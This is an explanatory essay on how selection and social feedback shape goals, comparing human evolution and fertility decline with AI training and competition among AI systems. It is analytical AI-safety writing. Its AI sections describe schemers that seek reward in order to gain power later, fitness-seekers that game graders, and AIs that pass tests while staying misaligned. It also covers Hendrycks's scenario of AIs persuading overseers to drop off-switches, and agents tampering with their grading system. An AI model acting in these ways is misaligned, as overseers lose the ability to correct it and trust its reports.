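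### Motives that score equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, applies this kind of reasoning to AI training. They ask which motives would make a model act in ways that cause those motives to survive training. They draw a graph of causes and effects in which doing well on a task leads to reward, and reward leads the algorithm to strengthen whatever produced the behaviour. What survives training influences how the model acts once people are using it. Those actions could bring the AI long-term power, which it could use for almost any purpose.

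An AI could aim at any point along this chain and still behave in the same way during training.

| What the AI aims at | Example | What could end its useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Things that lead to reward (a kludge) | Passing the visible tests and pleasing the user | A new kind of task, where these habits no longer help |
| Reward, or being selected (a fitness-seeker) | A high score on the current task | A way to get the score without doing the task |
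| Something that influence makes possible (a schemer) | Power to pursue an unrelated long-term goal | A good enough chance to take that power |

As with the mouse in the maze, the outcome then depends on which motive the learning algorithm finds most easily. Mallen's January 2026 essay for Redwood Research gives two reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously. First, a single goal that applies to every task is reinforced on every task, while each part of a kludge is reinforced only where it is useful. Second, a schemer also has a single goal, but it has to reason that seeking reward for now serves that goal. If nothing in training depends on this reasoning, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

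The same considerations would have favoured fitness-seeking humans, but people ended up with a set of makeshift drives instead, probably because our ancestors had no concept of fitness. Carlsmith notes that this obstacle disappears once a model understands how its training works.

Simplicity may still not decide the outcome, because training changes a model in small steps and each step has to improve the score. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and it has learned to collect round gold things. The easiest correction may be a slightly better idea of what a coin is. Learning to care about reward itself would also fix the error, but it may take more steps. Carlsmith sees this as a reason to think that training could reach the intended goal first. But he also worries that so many different long-term goals would lead to scheming that one of them may be close to whatever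 goal the model already has.

Mixed motives are possible too. A model might pursue both reward and anything made of gold, and this would not reduce its reward in an environment where coins are the only gold objects. If the environment also contained gold cupcakes that earn nothing, the model would waste time on them, and training would weaken its motive to pursue gold. How much that motive weakens depends on how often the cupcakes appear in training and how much reward the model loses by spending time on them.

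### Varieties of fitness-seeker

People often call this possibility reward-seeking, but Redwood Research argues that reward is only one of several targets an AI might adopt. An AI might want the highest total reward for an episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Or it might choose each action to maximise only that action's return, which counts rewards from that point on.

Suppose a task has two steps, and a grader marks each step at the end. At the second step, the AI finds a shortcut that raises the mark for that step from 3 to 4 but spoils the earlier work, cutting its mark from 10 to 5. An AI that wants reward for the whole episode will leave the shortcut alone, because a total of 13 is better than 9, but an AI that wants only the reward for its current step will take it, because 4 is better than 3. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of a task, in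 which case the two kinds of AI behave the same way.

An AI could also want influence after training and be willing to give up reward for it. What Mallen calls an honest test can distinguish such an AI from one that cares only about current reward. Developers give the AI control of its own training process inside an isolated container, tell it truthfully what they are doing, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about current reward should do so even if it expects the developers to then refuse to release it, while one that wants influence should hold back. The test works only if the AI believes the developers, and the AI has little reason to trust them if they have previously trained models against such tests.

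Developers who keep removing the AIs that fail their tests may therefore end up with misaligned AIs that are harder to detect. AIs that openly seek reward fail, while those that seek influence or scheme pass. This is a rather pure form of selection for fitness, since it removes AIs that put today's reward ahead of being kept. Developers can limit the effect by holding back some of their tests from training. But as Redwood Research notes, if training keeps producing misaligned AIs, the held-back tests only let developers keep finding them, and a company in a race may be tempted to train away the warning signs.

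The danger from an AI that seeks reward depends partly on how long an episode lasts. An AI that gets its reward after an hour of coding has little time to seize control. But if an AI treats a deployment lasting months as a single episode, taking control could become the best way to get a high score. It is also unclear what such an AI would do in ordinary use, when nobody is assigning a reward. Mallen thinks it might behave as if it were still in training, because it can't rule out that it is.

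One commenter, Habryka, objected that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, and Mallen agrees that this is its most important omission. An AI that thinks about its own motives might reorganise them in ways that nothing in training selected for. Mallen says this reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Humans lend the objection some support, since much of what they want comes from culture and their own thinking rather than from selection on their ancestors. Mallen also calls his types idealised and doesn't expect real models to match any of them exactly, though some current models show signs of motives resembling reward-seeking.

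### Conditions for caring about the target

Taken together, the models suggest four conditions under which selection or training would favour an agent that cares about the target itself.

1. The agent has a concept of the target.
2. Feedback about what serves the target is plentiful and arrives in time to use.
3. The target stays the same while the best means of reaching it keep changing.
4. Cases in which the target and its proxies come apart are common enough, for long enough, to remove agents that follow the proxies.

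Stability, the third condition, can count for or against caring about fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that if the same act were always best, selection could attach a reward to it. An agent that liked the act would then do as well as one that cared about fitness, and would spend less time thinking. Caring about the target is an advantage only when the agent keeps having to find new ways to reach it. But if the target keeps changing too, a desire for an earlier target is just another proxy.

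| Condition | Early humans | Modern humans | Current AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of the target | None | Available for less than two centuries | Often available, from text about how developers train models |
| Usable feedback | A handful of children, over decades | Good, when many families pool their records | Frequent scores, but sometimes only one mark for a long task |
| Stable target, changing means | Means changed slowly enough for many proxies to work | Means change within a lifetime | Tasks vary widely, and developers also revise what they reward |
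| Enough selection | Many generations, but no concept of fitness to favour | About seven generations since Darwin | Many updates, but few may separate reward from its proxies |

Early humans underwent an enormous amount of selection, but it could not favour caring about fitness because they lacked the concept of fitness and the knowledge needed to pursue it. Modern humans have both. The diet study that was hopeless for one parent needs 3,120 children in all, so 520 families with six children each could run it together. But selection has had little time to act since people gained this knowledge. If one person in a thousand had wanted inclusive fitness in Darwin's day, and this had brought 10% more surviving children in every generation since, about two in a thousand would want it today.

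Current models come closer to meeting the conditions than people ever have. Frequent changes to the tests may push models further towards caring about the score itself, because an aim as general as "find out what scores well here" still works after developers replace a grader, while a habit tuned to the old grader does not. But an aim such as "do what the user needs" also still works, provided the graders measure it accurately.

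Whether training favours a model that cares about the score therefore depends largely on the graders' mistakes. Suppose that in 2% of training tasks the grader rejects the honest solution and accepts a trick. A model that always works honestly can then score at most 98%, while one that cares about the score can reach 100%. Correcting those graders would close the gap. Another remedy that Redwood Research mentions is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may use such tricks. A model that wants to do as its developers ask can then also reach 100%, so training no longer favours the one that cares about the score.

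## The view that agents' influence on one another drives misalignment

An agent could understand fitness perfectly, get plenty of feedback and still lose out because of how others respond to it. Biologists, economists and scholars of culture have each developed versions of this claim, and some writers now apply it to competition among AI systems. If they are right, giving an AI the intended goal would not be enough, because the agents around it could make holding that goal a disadvantage or teach it a different one.

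The claim covers two outcomes. In the first, every agent pursues its own fitness without error, yet all of them end up with less of it. In the second, agents that want something besides fitness out-reproduce agents that want fitness alone. Inner misalignment arises only in the second case, where the agents' own goals depart from fitness.

### Three places where others' reactions act

Social feedback can affect which agents get copied, what each agent learns, and how an agent acts in the moment. Suppose a company's chatbot flatters its users more this year than last. Users may have preferred the more flattering of two candidate models, so the company kept that one. Or the company may have used users' ratings as a reward, and training made a blunt model more flattering. Or the model may not have changed, but more users now argue with it until it gives way.

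| Where feedback acts | Example in people | Example in AI | If the others stop reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents get copied | Generous people attract more partners and have more children | Users' preferences decide which model a company keeps | The mix of agents stays as it is until a new pressure changes it |
| What each agent learns | A teenager takes up skateboarding because friends admire it | Users' ratings change a model's weights | The habit lasts, at least for a while |
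| What an agent does at the moment | A driver slows down on seeing a police car | A model gives way to a user who keeps objecting | The behaviour stops |

A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. Retraining the chatbot to be blunt won't help for long if the company keeps choosing between models by asking users which they like.

### Trees, toxins and tails

The bushes that evolve trunks are a simple case in which every plant ends up worse off. Suppose a bush among bushes bears 100 fruits a year, while the first tree, which shades its neighbours, bears 110. Once trees are common, a tree bears 75 and a remaining bush only 50. A plant bears more fruit with a trunk whether its neighbours are bushes or trees, so trees take over and the average crop falls from 100 to 75. A plant that understood this and cared only about its own offspring would still grow a trunk. Frequency-dependent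 selection can therefore lower everyone's fitness even when nothing is wrong with any individual's goals.

Some frequency-dependent selection never reaches a stable state. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala describes bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote. They spread by killing their competitors, but once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin left, the antidote is a waste too, so bacteria that make neither become common, and a newcomer that makes both can start the cycle again. An agent with a fixed liking for making toxin would do well for only part of the cycle, while one that cared about fitness and could tell which stage it was in would do well throughout. Feedback from others can therefore favour caring about fitness, because it keeps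 changing the best way to achieve it.

Feedback can also reinforce itself. Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, use "runaway selection" for arms races within a species and for pairs of traits that reinforce each other, such as a display and the preference for it. The geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that mate choice could work this way. Peahens that prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their chicks tend to inherit both the tail and the preference. As long tails spread, so does the preference, which gives long-tailed males an even greater advantage in mating.

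The biologist Russell Lande put Fisher's idea into equations in 1981. For any average preference among females, there is a tail length at which the gain in matings balances the loss to predators. Suppose this balance point moves up by $a$ centimetres when the average preference rises by one centimetre, and that each centimetre of tail growth carries the preference up by $b$ centimetres through shared inheritance. If tails start one centimetre short of the balance point, growing that centimetre moves the point a further $ab$ centimetres away. Total growth is then

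$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

Tails stop growing after two centimetres when $ab$ is 0.5, and after ten when it is 0.9. When $ab$ is 1 or more, they keep growing, at least until predators become a greater danger or the population runs out of genetic variation.

A peahen who cared about fitness would have reason to choose a long-tailed mate if other peahens did, since they would reject her short-tailed sons. Runaway selection of this kind changes which choices increase a bird's fitness, rather than making birds pursue something that lowers it.

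The biologist Richard Alexander argued that a similar process shaped people. As our ancestors came to dominate predators and competing species, the main pressure on them came from other humans. Those who were better at forming alliances and predicting others' reactions had an advantage, which raised the standard for everyone else. Crespi and colleagues, including Alexander's collaborator Mark Flinn, extend this account. They propose that the process began in small, flexible groups whose members could move between camps, which also let useful ideas spread quickly.

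One argument for Alexander's view is that Darwin's explanation, a feedback loop between tool use and intelligence, has the wrong timing. Human ancestors walked upright for more than two million years before their brains changed much, and used tools for at least a million years before their brains grew. This counts against Darwin's explanation but doesn't confirm Alexander's, since alliances and rivalries leave little fossil evidence. If Alexander is right, social competition could explain why people care so much about approval and status. These drives would still have raised fitness while the evolutionary arms race lasted, so explaining why they might lower it now would also require a later change in conditions.

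### Preferences that others can see

Economists have studied how an agent's preferences affect its success when others can observe them. In their models, agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but selection depends on what they earn. Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari took this approach in 1992 to explain how a concern for fairness can survive selection. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004) prove a much more general result in *What to Maximize if You Must*. In almost every game where players can vary their actions by small amounts, and for almost every way of distorting what a player wants, some amount of distortion raises the player's earnings. Selection will therefore not produce a population of agents that want only to earn as much as possible.

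A game between two producers shows how this works. Each player chooses an output $x$, and the price falls as total output rises, so player $i$ earns

$$x_i\,(1 - x_i - x_j)$$

A player may also value output for its own sake, with weight $d$, and so tries to maximise these earnings plus $d_i x_i$. If the rival produces $x_j$, the player's preferred output is $(1 + d_i - x_j)/2$. When each player knows the other's $d$ and both choose their preferred output, the result is

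$$x_i = \frac{1 + 2d_i - d_j}{3}$$

| Player's $d$ | Rival's $d$ | Player's output | Rival's output | Player earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.071 | 0.124 |

Two players who care only about earnings get 1/9 each. A player with $d = 1/4$ earns more than that against a payoff-maximiser, because the payoff-maximiser knows its rival will produce a lot and so produces less itself. No player in the table makes a mistake. The payoff-maximiser in the second row responds as well as it can and still earns half as much as its opponent.

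Heifetz and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a small distortion. Suppose a player raises its output by 0.03 from one third. If the rival's output stayed the same, the player's payoff would fall by only 0.0009, because small departures from the best choice barely change the payoff. But the rival responds by cutting its own output by 0.015, which raises the player's payoff by about 0.0054.

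Once such players are common, they compete with one another. The most profitable $d$ against a rival with weight $d'$ is $(1-d')/4$, so the advantage of valuing output shrinks as others value it more. The process settles at $d = 1/5$, where each player's weight is the best reply to the other's. Both now earn 0.08, less than two payoff-maximisers would, but a payoff-maximiser who enters this population earns only 0.071. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives conditions under which a population converges on a single level of distortion like this one.

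A payoff-maximiser might try to get the same advantage by announcing that it will produce 0.5. The rival has no reason to believe it, because if the rival cut back to 0.25, the payoff-maximiser would earn most by producing 0.375. A real liking for output makes the threat credible. The economist Thomas Schelling described this use of commitment in 1960, and Robert Frank later argued that emotions can serve the same purpose. An agent that could bind itself another way, such as by signing a contract, could do just as well while caring only about earnings.

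Distortions can leave everyone better off. Suppose each player's output helps the other, so that a player earns $x_i(1 - x_i + x_j/2)$. Two payoff-maximisers then earn 0.444 each. Selection favours valuing output here too, because a player who works harder encourages the other to do the same. At the stable weight on output, $d = 1/11$, both players earn 0.463, although the same taste for output is harmful between rivals.

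The advantage disappears when others can't observe preferences. Take the population with $d = 1/5$, whose members all produce 0.4. A payoff-maximiser who enters unnoticed faces the same 0.4, produces 0.3 in reply and earns 0.09, while the others earn 0.08 among themselves. Its descendants take over, because valuing output now distorts the agent's own choices without changing anyone else's. If players can see each other's preferences in a fraction $q$ of their meetings, the stable weight in this game is

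$$d = \frac{2q}{9+q}$$

which comes to about 0.105 when they can see them half the time and 0.022 when they can see them one time in ten. The theory therefore depends heavily on whether preferences are hard to hide and hard to fake.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) finds that when preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient. The stable players in the game above earn only 0.08 each, although they could earn 0.125 by producing 0.25 each, because the game allows preferences to differ only in $d$. If any preference could arise, some agents might want to produce 0.25 with others like themselves and 0.4 with everyone else. They would earn 0.125 among themselves and do no worse than the existing players otherwise, so they would spread. Observable preferences can therefore lead to cooperation or to rivalry that lowers payoffs, depending on how precisely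 agents can respond to one another.

Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, draw a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Selection favours pure payoff-maximisers only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If agents with a rare preference meet one another unusually often, selection favours agents that care both about their own payoff and about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Copies of one AI model that mostly deal with one another might fit this description.

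Heifetz and colleagues also apply their result to delegation, where a player can gain by appointing someone whose preferences differ from its own. A firm that uses an AI system to negotiate might likewise do better if that system is visibly more aggressive than the firm. The firm would then be deliberately choosing an agent with the wrong goal, and its rivals would have reason to do the same.

In laboratory experiments, people give up money to reward or punish others, as the theory predicts. But kin selection, culture or habit could also explain this, so the experiments don't show that observable preferences were the cause.

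### What people copy from one another

Genes pass from parents to children, but people also copy the practices of teachers, friends and celebrities. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, showed in the 1980s that a practice can spread this way even if its followers leave fewer descendants.

Suppose followers of a warrior code have 20% fewer surviving children than other people, because many followers die young. Children start out with their parents' attitude to the code, but one child in five switches to the attitude of some famous adult, and followers are three times as likely as others to become famous. If 10% of adults follow the code, having fewer surviving children would alone reduce this to 8.2% in the next generation, but with imitation it rises to 11.5%. With these invented figures, the code keeps spreading until 60% of people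 follow it.

Selection on genes could in principle make people less impressed by fame. But people also learn useful things by imitation, such as how to hunt and which plants are safe to eat. As long as imitation helps on average, selection can preserve it, even though some of what people copy harms them. Imitation is then like the other proxies that people evolved, except that what people copy comes from others and can change within a generation. A norm of having small families could spread by imitation.

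Pope uses culture to explain why human capabilities rose so suddenly. In a 2023 reply, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to rely on this explanation. Other animals learn from one another too, but none has built up anything like human culture. If we don't know why our ancestors did, we can't be confident that nothing similar will happen among AI systems that exchange information.

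Robin Hanson worries about what he calls cultural drift. In his account, there were once many small societies, and war, famine and disease removed those with harmful norms. Today there are a few large cultures whose elites share many opinions, wealth protects these cultures from the effects of bad norms, and their norms change faster than before. Hanson therefore expects values to move away from what helps a society last, and his main example is low birth rates. Unlike the warrior code, which spread because imitation favoured it, cultural drift requires only that selection has become too weak to correct mistakes. Hanson's explanation is hard to test, because few cultures remain to compare and a harmful norm may take centuries to show its effects.

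### Competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applies the same reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems already meet the basic conditions for natural selection, because they vary, later systems retain features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to decide which ones spread. Since natural selection tends to favour selfishness, he concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

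He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has more options when breaking the law would help, so it tends to do better. Companies also check their AIs' work less and less as months pass without a serious error, because checking costs money and competitors have stopped doing it. Eventually AIs help to design their successors, and a new generation may take minutes to produce.

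In this scenario, the AIs also influence the people who select them. They may persuade their overseers that an off-switch is an unnecessary risk, become essential to power grids and financial systems, or take on human traits that win sympathy. Each of these makes people less able or less willing to remove them. An AI's behaviour then changes the standard by which people judge it, creating a social feedback loop.

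The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks overlooks the difference between blind selection and breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet the same conditions, but most breeds are friendly because people don't breed from dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, current AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

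They also point out that AI development differs from ordinary natural selection in other ways. Developers borrow ideas from competitors' models, so lineages mix. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small changes, and they can partly predict what a change will do.

Fierce competition between companies does not necessarily make their products dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer because customers and the public demanded it. They argue that even a hostile government would not want an AI that might turn on its makers.

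The comparison with aviation works only where buyers can see the danger and have reason to care about it. Plane crashes are public and kill the airline's own customers. An AI that hides its errors would be harder to spot, and one that harms outsiders while making money for its owner might sell well. Breeding can also go wrong when breeders measure the wrong thing, as with the hens that bullied their neighbours into laying less.

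But Hendrycks's example of looser rules doesn't establish his conclusion either. An AI that breaks the law for its owner's benefit is unscrupulous, but it may still be entirely obedient. The example would lead to an AI that pursues its own interests only if the AI's spread depended on something other than its usefulness to the people in charge.

Boudry and Friederich accept that selection might well produce the traits Hendrycks fears if advanced AIs reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. Boudry still takes this possibility seriously in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He finds the argument from selection better supported than the argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself because survival is useful for almost any goal.

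### When selection would favour helping people

Hendrycks and his critics disagree mainly about how much control people will keep over which AIs spread, and how well they will use that control. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes both factors in a model. In the model, copies of an AI belong to a lineage, such as a family of models with the same weights. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses all its resources to make more copies or uses a fraction $c$ of them to help people.

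Making people better off does not by itself give a lineage an advantage, because its competitors benefit just as much. But copies in a lineage can all fail together, for example after a fault in their shared weights. Suppose this happens with probability $p$ in each cycle, and that people then restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a selfish one with probability $1-s$. Helping then puts the lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times but saves some of its copies after a failure.

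The share of helpful actions that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

kept between 0 and 1. Here $h_A$ is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and $h_H$ is the capacity that people provide. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second shows how that value falls when people restore selfish copies by mistake or when the AIs can recover without them. The table uses a failure rate of 2% per cycle and a cost of 10%.

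| How accurately people choose ($s$) | AI's own recovery capacity, relative to people's | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

Even under the best conditions in the table, selection favours helping only a fifth of the time. Rewards in normal times can do much more. If people give each copy they favour extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of its normal yield, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever

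$$(2s-1)\,B \ge c$$

Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. If people choose correctly 80% of the time, a reward of about 17% is enough to offset a cost of 10%. At the same accuracy, restoring AIs after failures would favour no helpfulness.

These conditions may not last. If a lineage can protect itself with fewer resources by investing in its own recovery than by helping people, selection favours lineages that invest in themselves and stop helping. A growing number of AIs may also have to share a limited amount of human support, so each would gain less from it.

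People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which AIs have been helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from it, so in the model people who don't check do better than those who do. If careful people get some extra private benefit, they can do as well as the others, but only once there are enough of them to make the AIs more helpful.

The share of helpful AIs may also stay above zero but be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that selfish AI activity harms the human population and that this harm grows as AIs become more numerous. In 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions but different random failures, humans came out ahead in 52%. The settings are invented, so this isn't a forecast, but the simulations show that luck in the early generations can decide the outcome. If AIs can't recover at all without people, they can't drive the human population to zero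 in this model, because their own numbers collapse as the human population shrinks.

Punishing selfish AIs more severely can backfire when people judge them imperfectly. Moderate penalties favour real compliance, but under very strong ones, AIs can gain more by looking compliant or avoiding inspection. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which many agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

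The formula assumes that copies in the same lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't, but copies with identical weights often behave alike. If they all act together, mixing the two behaviours gives no protection. With the figures in the table and no capacity for self-recovery, selection then favours complete helpfulness when people choose with more than about 99.4% accuracy, and no helpfulness below that.

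The model also describes what AIs do and assumes nothing about what they want. A lineage could be helpful for thousands of cycles even if none of its AIs cared about people, and its helpfulness would decline over later generations if people stopped rewarding it. Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AIs correspond to a high $s$ and a low $h_A$, while Hendrycks expects AIs to lower $s$ and raise $h_A$.

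### Telling social feedback from learning dynamics

Social feedback often works through learning, as in AlphaGo's pool of networks, so explanations based on social feedback and learning dynamics overlap. If a company collects users' ratings once and trains a model on them for a year, the ratings come from people, but nobody reacts to the model, so learning dynamics alone explain what it learns. If users grow used to the model's flattery and start to mark down blunt answers, social feedback also helps explain what it learns.

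Some measurements can separate feedback's effects on which assistants companies run, what those assistants learn, and how they react to users. For example, if half of 100 AI assistants flatter users in 20% of their replies and half in 40%, the average is 30%. If companies are running 25 of the first kind and 75 of the second a year later, the average would be 35% even if no assistant had changed. If it is actually 40%, the other five points come from changes in individual assistants' behavior. Researchers could then test the same assistants, with their weights fixed, on a standard set of neutral questions. Whatever part of the increase disappears was a reaction to the users, and the rest was learned.

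Researchers could test whether learning alone would have produced the result by training two identical models, one among agents that keep adapting and one among agents that stay as they were at the start. If both models acquire the same unwanted goal, the feedback loop was not needed to produce it. If only the model among adapting agents acquires it, and the goal grows stronger as it becomes more common in the group, social feedback is the better explanation. In that case, a developer who corrected only that model and returned it to the same group should expect the goal to come back.

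## Evidence from the fall in human birth rates

Contraception is the standard example of people giving up what selection favoured, and the fall in birth rates is the part researchers can measure. They usually use the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the current year's birth rates. A population with few child deaths needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world average at about 2.25, less than half its level in the 1960s, and South Korea's rate that year was 0.75.

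The main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When birth rates should fall | How the descendants of small families should fare |
|---|---|---|
| Old drives meet new technology | Once effective contraceptives let people have sex without having children | They should be fewer |
| Parents still trade the number of children against care for each | Once raising a successful child becomes expensive | They should be richer, and on one version eventually more numerous |
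| Small-family norms spread between people | Once people hear from others who have small families, even if their own costs have not changed | They should be fewer, unless the norm happens to suit local conditions |

### Whether small families lower fitness

Fitness is relative, so a low national birth rate doesn't show that people are failing to maximise it. Researchers can only show that by comparing people within one population and checking whether those with more children end up with more descendants.

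Couples who have fewer children might not have fewer descendants in the long run, because parents with many children have less to give each one. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of such a trade-off in church records covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If the trade-off still held, a modern couple with two well-educated children might eventually have more descendants than a couple with five.

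Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace nearly all of these people's descendants up to 2009. People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and adult family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families with seven or more. Some of this social advantage lasted to the great-grandchildren of the original parents, and it was greatest in families that were already well off.

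But these advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but in later generations the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry than those of large families, and they had no more children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. They calculated how many more children each living descendant was likely to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. For example, a grandchild likely to have 1.2 more children adds 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3. The correlation between this total and the person's own number of children was 0.84. Fitness rose steadily across the whole range of family sizes, although the people in the study had only 1.7 children on average.

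Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by studying about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid children, but not more grandchildren. That sample included only men, and Goodman and colleagues warn that it may not have been representative. The Swedish study has neither problem, though it covers one region of a country with an unusually strong welfare state. People who have many children may also be healthier or have more help, so the correlation could overstate how many descendants an extra child would have added for someone who chose not to have one.

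On present evidence, people in rich countries have far fewer children than would maximise their fitness. A century without famine may be too short to rule out a long-term advantage for small families, since a lineage with a few well-provided children might survive a disaster that wiped out its poorer competitors. But the anthropologist Heidi Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to construct conditions in which such lineages outcompete others.

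### The cost of raising a child

Kaplan's own theory explains how a trade-off that once served fitness could now reduce it. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) starts from the fact that foraging takes years to learn. Selection therefore favoured parents who invested more in each child when skills were more useful. Foragers did not need a separate evolved rule for turning wealth into children, because their wealth was food. A well-fed mother became fertile again sooner after a birth, so extra food led to more children without anyone planning it.

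Money broke that link, since a large salary has no such effect on the body. Meanwhile, wages came to depend on schooling, so parents invested more in each child. Falling child mortality strengthened the effect because each birth became more likely to lead to twenty years of expense, and money spent on education became less likely to be lost through an early death.

The theory also explains how birth rates can fall below two without anyone wanting fewer than two children. People who spend longer in education and look longer for a partner start their families later, and some then can't have as many children as they hoped. If every couple wants two children but 20% have only one and 10% have none, the average is 1.6. Before reliable contraception, unplanned third and fourth children would have made up some of the difference.

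Evidence from rural Aragón, in Spain, fits the idea that cost affects how many children people have. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* uses men's height at 21 as a measure of living standards, and finds that short parents, who had mostly grown up poor, were more likely to stop having children early. The children of parents who stopped early grew taller on average than the children of parents who did not. Poor parents had an obvious financial reason to stop, and this pattern is hard to explain if small families spread only because people copied the rich.

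In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that people still weigh children against other things, as they always did. He supports this with older evidence of the same kind, quoting passages from *The Anthropology of Childhood* about foragers who limited their families without modern contraceptives. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Two anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry young children and feed them into their teens, also have smaller families than neighbouring farmers, whose children start work early.

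None of this shows that foragers sacrificed fitness. Suppose a mother who keeps moving camp has a 70% chance of raising one infant, but a second baby would cut each child's chance of survival to 30%. She would average 0.6 surviving children if she kept both and 0.7 if she killed the newborn, so killing it would leave her with more descendants. Three children per family is also enough for a population to grow if most of them survive.

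Another child did little harm to the survival or later reproduction of the Swedish parents' other children, so these parents faced no comparable choice. Sotala believes they were following the same rule as the foragers and had fewer children because children had become expensive. That may be right, but the expense was no longer a guide to how many descendants they would have.

### Birth rates before the pill

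Birth rates in most of Europe began to fall decades before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, which suggests that contraceptive technology was not the main cause. The largest study of the timing is the Princeton European Fertility Project, a comparison of several hundred provinces that the demographer Ansley Coale began in the 1960s. Its researchers dated the start of the decline to when fertility within marriage had dropped by 10%. According to Kaplan and colleagues' summary of this work, most of Europe reached that point between 1880 and 1920, while in France the decline began at the start of the nineteenth century.

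Couples in the early decline relied mostly on withdrawal, along with abstinence, abortion and, later, condoms. Cannell says in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that people have used things like condoms for at least 5,000 years, though he gives no source. Simple methods could lower birth rates a lot. People in the Uppsala study typically had their first child in the 1940s or early 1950s, and they averaged 1.7 children, which is below replacement. But modern contraceptives don't always reduce family size. Colleran notes that users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than women who don't use them, because people also use contraception to space births.

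Technology still matters to the analogy because it makes avoiding a birth easier and more reliable. But a couple who practise withdrawal for twenty years are making a considerable effort to have fewer children, and the desire for sex and the invention of the pill don't explain why they wanted fewer.

The Princeton project's other main finding was that no particular level of wealth, city life or child survival reliably set off the decline. Culture seemed to matter independently of these conditions. In Belgium, French-speaking districts began to limit births earlier than neighbouring Flemish ones. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) reports that neighbouring populations at similar levels of development have often diverged in fertility when language, religion or ethnicity divided them, while declines have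 spread between regions that shared a language or religion despite economic differences.

We would expect this if people learned about small families by talking to one another. But provinces are large, and people on either side of a language border may also differ in schooling or in the work open to women. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane and others have also criticised the 10% threshold. If a fifth of couples cut their births by a third, the average falls by less than 7%, so the project would have recorded no decline. Its dates may therefore miss an early phase in which particular groups responded to changes in their own costs.

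### Relatives, neighbours and television

The kin-influence hypothesis, proposed by Lesley Newson and her colleagues, uses inclusive fitness to explain how norms about family size change. Relatives share genes, so selection may have made people slightly more encouraging about having children when they talk to relatives than when they talk to friends. When people moved away for work and schooling, they heard less from relatives and more from people with no genetic interest in their children, so, on this account, the normal family size gradually fell.

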